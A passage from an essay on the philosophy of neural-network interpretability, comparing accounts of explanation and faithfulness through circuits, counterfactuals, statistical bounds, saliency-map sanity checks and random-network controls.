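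If we exclude the bound from interpretability research, probe results become the field's main examples of statistics. Probe results don't explain a model's behaviour until someone intervenes, so it is easier to maintain that every explanation in the field shows how a particular model's output depends on its inputs or internal parts. If we include the bound, showing such a dependence cannot be a necessary criterion, because the bound explains errors without identifying one in any particular model. Excluding the bound would not help someone who wants a criterion for all explanations of neural networks, however, because it explains something about them whether or not we call it interpretability.

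## What the four cases share and where they differ

Rice and Rohwer arrived at the cluster view by listing the features of seven kinds of explanation and looking for one that all seven share. We can do the same with the four cases from interpretability research. Nobody seems to have explicitly applied their account to interpretability, so the comparison is an inference from two literatures that have mostly developed separately.

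| Case | Cites causes | Describes organized parts | Shows counterfactual dependence | Cites a law or theorem | Makes the outcome expected | Contains idealizations | One model or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for choosing the right name | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the backups frozen | No | Yes, on average | Arguably | One |
| Addition algorithm matched to a network | Yes | Partly | Yes, if we limit the maps | No | Yes | Only if the match is imperfect | One |
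| Counterfactual for a refused loan | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Only if we read it as advice | One |
| Lower bound on false statements | Partly | No | Yes, for the minimum error rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many |

### The entries someone might dispute

The loan explanation cites a cause, because changing the recorded income alone would have changed the model's output. The lower bound is harder to classify. When Miao and Kearns raised the singleton rate, the proportion of facts that appear only once, their models made more errors, so the singleton rate causes errors. But one step in the proof isn't causal. A model that gives 20% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't learned has an error rate of nearly 20%, but the first doesn't cause the second, because they are almost the same quantity.

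The matched algorithm only partly describes how the network's parts are organized, because it locates a + b without showing how they compute it.

Three of the entries for counterfactual dependence come with a condition. If we remove GPT-2 small's name mover heads, it still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one unless we also freeze the backup heads. An unrestricted alignment map can match a network to almost any algorithm for its task. The lower bound doesn't imply that a particular model would make fewer errors if fewer facts appeared only once.

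We can, however, ask what explains the lowest error rate that a calibrated base model could achieve. Kalai and colleagues showed that, given enough training data, this rate is close to the singleton rate, so it would have been much lower if the singleton rate had been 1% instead of 20%.

An algorithm covers every possible input, much as a law covers every case, but the claim that a network follows the algorithm is not a law in the usual sense because it concerns only that network.

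The circuit leads us to expect the right name on average, though how closely it matches the model varies widely between sentences. The loan explanation doesn't give us reason to expect the refusal. An applicant who learns that an income of 4 would have been enough can't deduce that the lender would refuse her at 3, unless she assumes that a lower income never helps.

If we explain the model's preference by the circuit alone, we treat the other 118 heads as if they didn't respond to which names occur. This isn't quite true, since the circuit keeps only 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Some people would call this an omission rather than an idealization. Kalai and colleagues' assumption that the training text contains no errors is a clearer case of idealization, because they make it deliberately, knowing it is false. The loan explanation is true of the model and becomes an idealization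 only if the applicant reads it as advice, because that reading assumes her savings would stay the same if her income rose.

### What the table implies

Idealizations are something an explanation may tolerate, not something that helps it explain, so we can leave them out. Write C for citing causes, P for describing organized parts, D for counterfactual dependence, L for citing a law or theorem and E for making the outcome expected. If we count only the entries that begin with "yes", the cases have these features:

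- circuit: {C, P, D, E}
- matched algorithm: {C, D, E}
- refused loan: {C, D}
- lower bound: {D, L, E}

The four sets have only D in common, as did the five lists that Rice and Rohwer treat as sufficient. If we also counted partial entries, C would be in every set too. This is unsurprising on Woodward's account, where a cause is something that changes the outcome when we intervene on it. But D is the better candidate for what all four cases share, because it also covers the non-causal part of the proof.

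We can simplify further. If the loan explanation really is an explanation, C and D are enough, and the extra features of the circuit and the matched algorithm only make them better explanations or explanations of a particular kind. This leaves two sufficient sets, {C, D} and {D, L, E}, or

D ∧ [C ∨ (L ∧ E)]

Each case satisfies D because it shows what the outcome depends on, either by citing a cause or by deriving the outcome from a theorem. A probe result on its own does neither, so D also helps to exclude something that doesn't explain.

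If the four cases really are explanations, they can show that a feature isn't necessary, but they can't show that D is necessary, because another explanation might lack it. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes two kinds of explanation that we can use as further tests.

One case is a theorem about what networks can compute. Under certain conditions, a network whose neurons respond along an S-shaped curve can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Räz says that such results explain how networks could represent these functions, but not how trained networks actually come to do so. The explanation does show dependence, because if the neurons responded along a straight line, the network would compute only a linear function, however many layers it had, and could not approximate a curve.

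The other is the answer a lender might give when an applicant asks which input led to a decision, such as that her income was 3 and her savings were 2. Räz thinks this is a partial explanation, although it doesn't contrast the decision with any alternative. It cites causes without telling her what would have changed the outcome, which seems to favor the cluster view. But if the lender also mentioned her phone number, which the model ignores, that part of the answer would explain nothing, because the decision doesn't depend on it. An explanation may therefore need to cite something the outcome depends on, even if it doesn't say how the outcome depends on it.

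### One kind of dependence or several?

The four explanations relate different kinds of things. The circuit relates components to a preference between names, and the matched algorithm relates internal variables to an output. The loan explanation relates an input to a decision, and the bound relates a body of training text to the errors of a population of models. A critic could therefore say that "dependence" is only a shared name for several features.

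Räz's way of sorting explanations makes the comparison more exact. He classifies them by which part of machine learning supplies the explanans and which supplies the explanandum. The parts include the data, the training procedure, the model and the function from inputs to outputs that the model computes. Applied to the four cases, this gives

- circuit and matched algorithm: model → function;
- refused loan: function → single output;
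- lower bound: data and training procedure → functions of many models.

The same relation can hold between different kinds of things. An elephant is heavier than a mouse in the same sense that Jupiter is heavier than Mars. It matters more whether we use the same test to decide if the dependence holds.

For the circuit, the matched algorithm and the loan, we change a value somewhere in a computation, let the rest run (apart from anything we hold fixed) and look at the output. An applicant's income and an activation are both values in the computation, though the income comes earlier. The main complication is that removing a component to explain a network's general ability also changes the network whose ability we are explaining.

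The bound needs a different test, in which we compare possible training sets and prove what errors any calibrated model would make after training on them. We don't change any value inside a model. So the four cases in the table involve at most two kinds of dependence. Monists such as Reutlinger and their critics disagree about whether those two are really one, and interpretability research doesn't settle the question. It does show that the difficulty arises only for explanations that rely on mathematical proof.

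Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, combines a single idea of dependence with several kinds of explanation. Yao adopts Woodward's view of causes and argues that we ask for explanations in order to find points where we can intervene. The kinds differ in what we want to change:

- Diagnostic explanations identify the mechanisms in a model that contributed to a particular output.
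- Expectation explanations describe a model's general regularities, such as how robust it is.
- Explication explanations make an output understandable to a particular person.
- Role explanations justify using the model in its social setting.

Yao puts Shapley values and LIME in the diagnostic group, and a tool for exploring what-if questions in the explication group. The singleton bound would probably belong with expectation explanations. None of these kinds of explanation can replace another. For example, we can find out whether someone was entitled to write a prescription by asking if they are a trained doctor, but we have to look at their judgement and instruments to find out why the prescription was wrong.

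However, the interventions play a different role in each kind of explanation. A diagnostic explanation cites what we would change, such as an input feature. We can improve an explication explanation by redesigning the interface that presents it, but the explanation doesn't cite the interface. A rule that doctors must review a model's diagnoses might help explain why a mistaken diagnosis didn't reach a patient, but not why the model made it. Yao's account therefore unifies these kinds by what people can do with them, which is a looser criterion than requiring each explanation to show what its explanandum depends on.

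### Do older accounts of explanation still apply?

Most of the columns in the table come from accounts that philosophers developed for the natural sciences. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks need no new ones. Their example is a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and it agreed with experts on 77% of the test images. Erasmus and his co-authors apply four existing accounts to it:

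- Deductive-nomological, also called covering-law: we list every weight (the parameters that set the strength of the connections) and every input value, and deduce the classification.
- Inductive-statistical: we cite the training procedure and the data, which make it probable that the network is accurate.
- Causal-mechanical: we trace how signals pass through the layers and interact.
- New mechanist: we describe the nodes and layers, what each does and how their arrangement produces a classification.

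They also argue that complexity can't make something unexplainable. If we deduce a classification from ten premises, then replace one of them with a thousand premises that together imply it, the deduction is still valid but much harder to understand. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

This sets a low standard for explanation. Erasmus and colleagues say that adding irrelevant claims about hexed salt to an explanation of why salt dissolves makes the explanation markedly worse, but it is still an explanation. They think Woodward's account may help with problems of relevance, but they don't make it a condition of explainability. As they describe the four accounts, they share only an explanans, an explanandum and some process connecting the two. Rice and Rohwer would call that common structure trivial.

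In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that their claim is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes of an output, whether or not anyone can describe them. It is false if the claim is that we can always give a true description of those causes. He concentrates on the deductive-nomological account and makes three main objections.

He argues that a network's weights are not laws, because Hempel required laws to be general and a list of weights describes a single artefact. This is plausible, although it fits awkwardly with his earlier remark that a model resembles a law because it covers infinitely many inputs. Even if he is right, he has shown only that the deduction isn't a covering-law explanation. It could still be causal or mechanistic, since neither kind of explanation needs laws.

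He also argues that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings of them would fit the training data equally well. That is a problem for someone who has only the data, but a researcher who has the model can read its weights directly.

His remaining objection is that the network transforms its inputs in so many intertwined ways that we can't make sense of how they relate to the output, even if we know all the weights. Erasmus and colleagues can agree and call this a failure of understanding. Páez thinks people wanted understanding in the first place. He proposes to speak of "understandable AI" and to judge understanding by how successfully a person uses a system. By that standard, a simplified model can be good enough even if it is strictly false.

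This may suit a doctor who has to decide when to rely on a classifier, but it is less suited to explaining why the classifier behaves as it does. Someone could learn from experience which loan applications a model approves, and use the model successfully, without knowing what its decisions depend on.

Räz disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues more directly. In his view, the complete history of an output, including the whole model and all its training data, is not an explanation, because it is too large for anyone to grasp. He holds that an explanation must be sufficiently graspable and sufficiently grounded in facts. So although he is a pluralist, he proposes two necessary criteria.

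If graspability is necessary, the table needs a column for it. A complete list of the mammogram network's weights cites causes, makes the classification expected and lets us calculate what would have happened if any value had been different. But we would have to run the network again for every question, and the list doesn't show which of its thousands or millions of numbers matter.

Whether the list is a bad explanation or not an explanation depends partly on what we mean by "explanation". The word can mean a set of true statements with the right connection to the outcome, or something that one person can give to another. In either sense, graspability can't replace counterfactual dependence. The date is a graspable answer to why a chip has so many transistors, but it doesn't explain the number.

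### How far pluralism goes

Räz warns against using the variety of explanations in science as evidence about interpretability. Machine learning is not the same thing as science, so even if there are many kinds of scientific explanation, it doesn't follow that explanations of neural networks are equally varied. Philosophers have no agreed theory of scientific explanation, and fitting an explanation of a neural network into one of their theories doesn't show that the explanation is good, because the theory may be wrong.

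This limits what we can infer from Rice and Rohwer. Even if they have shown that explanations in general have no necessary criterion, explanations of neural networks might still have one. Similarly, vertebrates have no single way of breathing, but all birds breathe with lungs. The reverse inference is safer, since a feature that some explanation of a network lacks can't be necessary for explanation in general.

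Räz hopes for a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, with a limited set of acceptable answers to each. He would call this a heterogeneous theory of explanations. It would resemble a cluster account, except that he also requires every explanation to be graspable and grounded in facts.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is closer to the cluster view. It holds that a metaphysical relation between events, such as causation, is sometimes sufficient for an explanation but not necessary. When the relation isn't sufficient, what else is needed depends on the situation and the audience, so no single answer is certain to explain a decision to everyone. But the paper doesn't specify definite sets of features, so we can't use its account to check whether a particular answer explains anything.

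Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call their position strongly pluralist. They hold that different phenomena have different kinds of explanation, and that we can often explain a single phenomenon in several ways. But because we usually have no independent record of the right answer, they also propose two requirements for telling which explanations to trust.

Explanatory robustness concerns agreement between methods. Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same case, and different explanations of different cases. Explanation method robustness concerns a single method. Let z be an input together with its output, X(z) the method's explanation of it, d′ a measure of the distance between cases and d a measure of the distance between explanations. Then, for suitable thresholds,

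d′(z₁, z₂) < ε implies d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ implies d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second condition, because different cases sometimes have the same explanation. They also apply similar conditions to whole models.

Existing methods often fail. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most, can look very similar for a trained network and one with random parameters. Adding a constant to every input can also change some of these maps, even though the network's predictions stay the same. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible alignment maps have a related fault, since they matched the same algorithm to trained and untrained language models.

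Agreement between methods is a less reliable guide. In the loan example, two measures of distance lead to different explanations, and both are true. We could say that the two methods have different goals, but unless we have a way to decide when goals are the same, we could excuse any disagreement this way.

Schuster and Boge present robustness as necessary for trusting an explanation, but they concede that consistent explanations can still be wrong and leave open how strongly robustness correlates with correctness. Robustness is therefore not a criterion for being an explanation. A method that often fails can still give a correct explanation in a particular case.

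*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* applies pluralism to the parts of a network. The paper rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition for researchers to discover. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct, and a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism while having a mechanism of its own. Similarly, sparse autoencoders divide activations into more or fewer features depending on researchers' choices, so a broad feature in one analysis may split into several narrower ones in another. Many researchers instead treat this splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features.

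On this view, a good decomposition helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. So although the paper accepts different ways of dividing a system into parts, they must all meet a standard that involves dependence. This pluralism also doesn't resolve every conflict. Méloux and colleagues found incompatible accounts of what the same neurons compute on the same inputs, and these accounts aren't related as organs are to cells.

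### What makes an explanation mechanistic

A cluster theorist denies that all explanations have a necessary criterion, but can accept that a particular kind of explanation has several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four for mechanistic interpretability:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the neural network itself. A chatbot also includes software that chooses words from the network's probabilities, and it may search the web or call other programs. An explanation of how all of this works together is a system-level explanation.
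- Ontic: the explanation refers to real entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that some work on the efficiency of circuits is not ontic, because it relies on a hypothesized measure of efficiency.
- Causal-mechanistic: the explanation follows a continuous chain from cause to effect and leaves no unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: some possible observation or experiment could show that the explanation is wrong.

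Strictly, their definition only makes these conditions sufficient, but they also use the conditions to separate the field from its neighbours, so they evidently mean them to be necessary too. The model-level condition is partly historical. They say researchers could have looked for causal mechanisms in whole systems, but the field happened to form around networks.

The loan explanation is model-level and falsifiable, because we can run the model with an income of 4 and see what it does. It isn't causal-mechanistic, since it doesn't describe the steps between the income and the decision. It can still be an explanation of another kind, just as football is a game even though it doesn't need a board like chess does.

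The matched algorithm comes closer, but it has gaps. So does the name circuit, which leaves out most of what the MLP layers do. If "no unexplained gaps" is a strict requirement, the name circuit is not a mechanistic explanation, even though it is the best-known circuit in a language model. If it is a matter of degree, the requirement needs a limit on how large a gap can be.

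## Whether faithfulness is the shared criterion

An explanation with gaps leaves something out, but an explanation can also be wrong. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of her savings, when its model uses only her income. She still doesn't know why the model refused her. This suggests another criterion that all explanations of neural networks might share:

1. An account that is false of a model does not explain the model.
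2. To be faithful to a model is to be true of it.
3. So every explanation of a model must be faithful to it.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But researchers use "faithful" in several senses, and idealizations make the first premise less obvious than it looks.

### Faithful and merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They think confusing the two is dangerous. For example, if a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, convincing reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction may be worse than no reasons at all.

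An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no special part in the answer. This is a problem for Páez's proposal to judge understanding by how successfully a person uses a system.

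It is harder to say what a model's reasoning process is. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition, only tests that rely on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.

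They report these assumptions without defending them, and at least two are false in general. Two networks that make the same predictions might add three digits differently, one computing a + b first and the other b + c. And if a lender approves anyone with a home or a guarantor, the two features don't contribute independently.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid the first assumption by distinguishing behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the same steps. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that the activations it predicts closely match the model's at every layer. For example, suppose a network adds a, b and c by computing b + c first, while the explanation computes a + b first. For the input (1, 2, 3), the explanation predicts a 3 at the middle step but the network has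 a 5, so the explanation is not explanatorily faithful even though both give 6.

They believe that each network has a unique ideal explanation, in terms of the structures it has learned, for researchers to uncover. They support this with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions, its success would be a miracle unless the explanation were at least roughly true.

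This is a reason to think such an explanation is roughly true, but not that it is the only one. Several descriptions can fit the same activations, as Méloux and colleagues showed with their small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) itself mentions two studies of the same model on the same algorithmic task that proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms, both apparently valid.

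### What each test checks

Researchers rarely compare every activation with a prediction. They test each kind of explanation in its own way.

| Explanation | Usual test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the outputs | Whether each part works as described |
| Matched algorithm | Swap activations and compare the outputs | Whether a different algorithm would also pass |
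| Feature attribution | Delete the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the output changes | Whether it changed because the new input is unnatural |
| Counterfactual | Run the model on the changed input | How the model treats other inputs |
| Statistical bound | Check the proof and compare the bound with observed error rates | Why a model does worse than the minimum |

The deletion test for attributions has two common versions. Let f be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, x the full input and r the parts that the attribution ranks highest. Then

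comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If the attribution is faithful, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency close to zero. Suppose a model is 95% confident that "The film was surprisingly good" is a positive review, and the attribution ranks "good" highest. If the model's confidence falls to 55% when "good" is removed and to 90% when only "good" is kept, comprehensiveness is 40 percentage points and sufficiency is 5.

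However, few reviews end with "surprisingly", so the model may have seen almost no sentences like this in training. Its confidence may have fallen because the sentence is broken and not because "good" is missing. We could replace "good" with another word to keep the sentence natural, but the result would depend on which word we choose, such as "long" or "bad".

Deletion tests can also count against a correct attribution. If an applicant has both a home and a guarantor and either is enough, Shapley values give each feature half the credit. Deleting only one changes nothing, so the attribution seems wrong unless we also try deleting both.

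Counterfactual explanations are much easier to test. If the model approves the applicant when we change her income to 4, then an income of 4 would have been enough. This test works even if the changed input is unnatural, because the claim is about that input. But if the lender also says that this is the smallest change that would have worked, one run can't confirm it, because we would need to know that every smaller change would have failed.

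We test an explanation based on a statistical bound by checking whether the bound's assumptions hold, because the bound doesn't describe the steps inside a model. Suppose a calibrated base model learns from a billion examples with a singleton rate of 20%, which guarantees an error rate of at least about 18.9%. If we observed an error rate of only 5%, the theorem would still be valid, but one of its assumptions must be false for this model. Perhaps the facts follow a pattern that the model has learned. An error rate of 60% would be consistent with the bound, so only rates below the bound can refute the explanation.

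### Explanations that language models write

We can also ask a language model to explain its own answer in words. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, examine several tests of whether such explanations are faithful. For example, researchers

- insert words that change the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions them;
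- add a hint such as "the suggested answer is A", and check whether the explanation admits its influence;
- put a mistake into the model's written reasoning, and check whether the final answer changes.

Each test has weaknesses. For instance, a model that can answer without its written reasoning may ignore a mistake in that reasoning because it doesn't need the text.

Parcalabescu and Frank's main objection is that all of these tests compare a model's outputs with each other without examining the process that produced them. The tests therefore measure self-consistency, which in their view is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might be consistent even if it produced its answers and its explanations by different processes. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely.

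They propose a measure that gets closer to the model's workings. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. They argue that the contributions must be similar if the explanation is faithful, but they present the measure only as a better test of self-consistency.

But if faithfulness is truth about the model, even this similarity isn't necessary. A researcher can correctly explain a model's answer even if nothing in the researcher's brain resembles the process that produced the answer. Where an explanation comes from affects how much we should trust it, but not whether it is true.

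### One property or several?

Tests with conflicting results might still measure the same property, just as two thermometers in the same room can give different readings. Every test except the self-consistency tests compares a claim about one or more models with what those models do. The claim depends on the kind of explanation. In a circuit explanation, the claim is that certain heads are enough to produce a preference, while in a counterfactual explanation it is that a certain change would have reversed a decision.

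We can therefore treat faithfulness as one property, the truth of what an explanation claims about the model. A road map without hills can be accurate because it makes no claims about them. Similarly, the loan explanation is faithful even though it describes no internal steps. On this view, behavioural and explanatory faithfulness measure the truth of different claims, and an explanation needs explanatory faithfulness only if it makes claims about steps.

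### Does an explanation have to be true?

Idealizations are the main challenge to the first premise. To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues held the heads outside it at their average outputs. But a component may never take its average value. If its activation is 0 for half the sentences and 10 for the rest, its average is 5, and an account on which it stays at 5 is false of every sentence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't count explanations that rely on unreal entities as part of mechanistic interpretability, but they still call them explanations. In physics, some explanations seem to require a false assumption, such as that a system has infinitely many particles.

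We can defend the premise by distinguishing what we claim in an explanation from the assumptions we use to support it. We claim that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's average preference for the right name if we hold the other heads at their averages. This is true, and nobody claims that the other heads actually stay there. Likewise, Kalai and colleagues claim that calibrated base models would make errors even if their training text contained none, and we can accept this without believing that the text is free of errors.

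This defence has a weakness, because these claims are about an altered network and an imaginary training text. To explain the real model, we also have to claim that it is similar enough to the idealized one, and similarity comes in degrees.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to be unfaithful to some degree. They argue that an explanation is an approximation that leaves out information, so it must differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. For example, if we explain the addition network's confidence only by the total of the digits, we have to predict the same confidence for (1,2,3) and (3,2,1). If the network is 99% confident about one and 97% about the other, our prediction is wrong for at least one of them.

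The argument doesn't cover explanations that make no claim about such differences. But many explanations claim to hold for a range of inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg reasonably recommend grading faithfulness by task or by region of the input space. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

If faithfulness comes in degrees, it can still be necessary for explanation, even though there is no natural cut-off for how much is needed. Requiring perfect faithfulness would exclude nearly everything, including the name circuit, while requiring any amount above zero would exclude almost nothing. Similarly, a heap of sand needs many grains, although no exact number is the minimum.

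Hempel's distinction between potential and true explanations shows that part of the dispute is about words. A potential explanation has every feature of an explanation except, perhaps, truth. For example, chemists once explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Their account would explain burning if it were true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation also don't require faithfulness. Suppose someone names the wrong heads as the ones that copy "Mary" to the output. This account could still concern the network itself, refer to real heads, go step by step and be falsifiable. It would then be valid by their definition but unfaithful. The two inconsistent mechanisms they mention can both be potential explanations, even though at most one can be true.

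Faithfulness is therefore necessary for a true explanation but not for a potential one. An applicant who asks why a model refused her wants a true explanation. The lender cited her savings, which would have explained the refusal if the model had used them, but it did not.

### A copy of the weights and a lookup table

Even perfect faithfulness may not be enough to explain a model. An exact copy of GPT-2 small has the same outputs and the same activations at every layer as the original, so it meets the definition of explanatory faithfulness perfectly. But like the complete list of the mammogram network's weights, the copy doesn't show which of its numbers matter.

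Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a similar case, a complete record of the network's computation on one input. They note that this record is a formal proof that the network gives its output on that input. They consider it an explanation, but a trivial one, and typically not a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

A lookup table for the addition network needs 1,000 rows, one for each set of three digits. It always gives the right output, so it is behaviourally faithful. Without intermediate steps, it seems to lack explanatory faithfulness, but we can add a column for every activation in the network so that it matches at every layer too. Such a table would be enormous for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words.

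The copy and the table can each explain at least a little. From a table of the lender's decisions, we can pick out the applicant's row and another row with a higher income, which together give a counterfactual explanation of her refusal. The copy lets us try any intervention we like. Both contain plenty of information about counterfactual dependence, so we can't exclude them by requiring dependence as well as faithfulness.

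They don't explain how the network adds or why the model prefers a name. Someone could work this out from the facts they contain, much as someone could work out the most common surname from a phone book.

A limit on length would exclude both the copy and the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of an explanation people can understand should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not grow with the number of possible inputs. The copy is as long as the list of parameters, and the table gets longer with every input.

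But the result depends on how we measure simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give several measures. One is the length of the explanation as written, which counts against the table. Another is the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. A program of a few lines could print the whole addition table without the activations, so by this measure the table is almost as simple as the rule "add the three digits".

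They also treat simplicity and similar virtues as signs that an explanation is true. But the table is as true of the network's outputs as the rule is, and we still prefer the rule, because it shows what the 1,000 rows have in common.

### Maps that look right for any network

The copy and the table are philosophers' examples, but interpretability researchers have met pseudo-explanations in their own results. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a simple test for them. If a saliency map of a picture depends on what a network has learned, it should change when we replace the network's parameters with random numbers. They randomized all the layers at once, one after another until every layer was random, and one at a time with the other layers left intact.

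They illustrate the idea with the function

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

One method explains the output by how quickly it changes with each input, which gives (w₁, w₂). For the lender whose score is twice the income plus the savings, the explanation is (2, 1). If we replace the weights with −0.3 and 1.7, the explanation becomes (−0.3, 1.7), so the method passes.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes a second test, which compares a normal network's maps with those of a network trained on the same pictures with shuffled labels. According to that review, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM don't depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, only two fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For most methods, the maps of a handwritten zero looked very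 similar whether the training labels were correct or random.

A map that stays the same whatever the network has learned can't show what it has learned. But maps of very different networks may look alike because of the pictures used to test the method. If a picture contains one digit on an empty background, there is little to highlight except the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with more than one object. It compared a network trained to recognize the digit, another trained to recognize the shape, and a random one. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each trained network's answer, and these maps clearly differed from its maps for the random network. So the same method can pass or fail the test depending on the data.

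### Explanation as statistical inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this kind of control to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 locations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should produce about 50 false alarms.

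The paper calls a result a dead salmon if the same analysis gives an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its demonstration, BERT with random parameters processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the reviews were positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes these spurious correlations. Other cases are harder, because the results are far better than chance but no better than those from a random network.

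To avoid such errors, the paper treats an explanation as something we infer from data, much as a statistician estimates an average. A researcher first has to choose

- the queries, which are questions about the network, and a distribution μ that gives each query a weight;
- the class of explanations to consider, such as circuits or linear probes;
- an error measure D.

Let q(N) be the true answer to query q about the network N, and S(q) the answer that the explanation e implies. The expected error is

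L(e) = E[D(q(N), S(q))]

where we draw q from μ. The best explanation is the one with the lowest expected error. The choices depend on our purposes, but once we have made them, which explanation is best is an objective matter.

Several familiar scores are special cases. If the queries are equally weighted activation swaps, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, then 1 − L(e) is interchange intervention accuracy. If the queries are ablations and the explanations are circuits, L(e) measures how far a circuit is from being behaviourally faithful.

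The paper's main concern is that several explanations often tie for the lowest error. In its simplest example, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components A and B, and then outputs A ∨ B. Either component alone would be enough, like the mains and the generator in the hospital. If we judge a circuit only by whether it predicts the network's output for each X, then {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfect. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't break the tie, because {A} and {B} are the same size.

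Testing more interventions helps. Suppose X is 0 and we set A to 1. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit {B}, which omits A, predicts 0. A similar intervention on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}. In a large network, however, we may not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

The framework also includes a test against random networks. We measure how well an explanation fits the trained network, repeat the whole analysis on R random networks, and calculate

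p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (R + 1)

If none of 100 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the result is no evidence that training made a difference.

The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe:

| What the probe predicts | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, from BERT | Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from random networks |
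| Parts of speech, from BERT | Only the middle layers beat random networks |
| The location of places, from a small Pythia model | The last layers clearly beat networks with random layers |

For the places, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. These embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Because both networks used the same trained embeddings, the comparison measures only the effect of the layers.

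Using L(e) as the argument's general measure of faithfulness raises a problem, because the paper's own list of special cases includes performance scores, where the "explanation" is a single number. If we ask how often the mammogram network agrees with experts, "77%" is a perfect answer, but it doesn't explain anything the network does. We can exclude it by choosing different queries, but then we need a reason to think an explanation should answer those queries. By design, the framework leaves the choice of queries to the researcher.

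### Faithful descriptions of random networks

An explanation of a random network can be true, although the dead salmon suggests that it must be false. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. A language model wrote a description of each feature in a sample, based on examples of text that activated the feature. The researchers scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognize which words activated the feature.

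The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that these features were more abstract. The usual scores didn't capture this difference.

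Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving patterns in its input, and that a sparse autoencoder may describe this computation faithfully. "This feature responds to the word *Tuesday*" can be true of a random network. It becomes a pseudo-explanation only if we offer it as an account of something the network has learned. Comparing a network with random ones therefore tests whether a description is relevant to what we want to explain, not whether it is true.

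Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a sparse autoencoder can describe activations well without identifying most of the features that make them up. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

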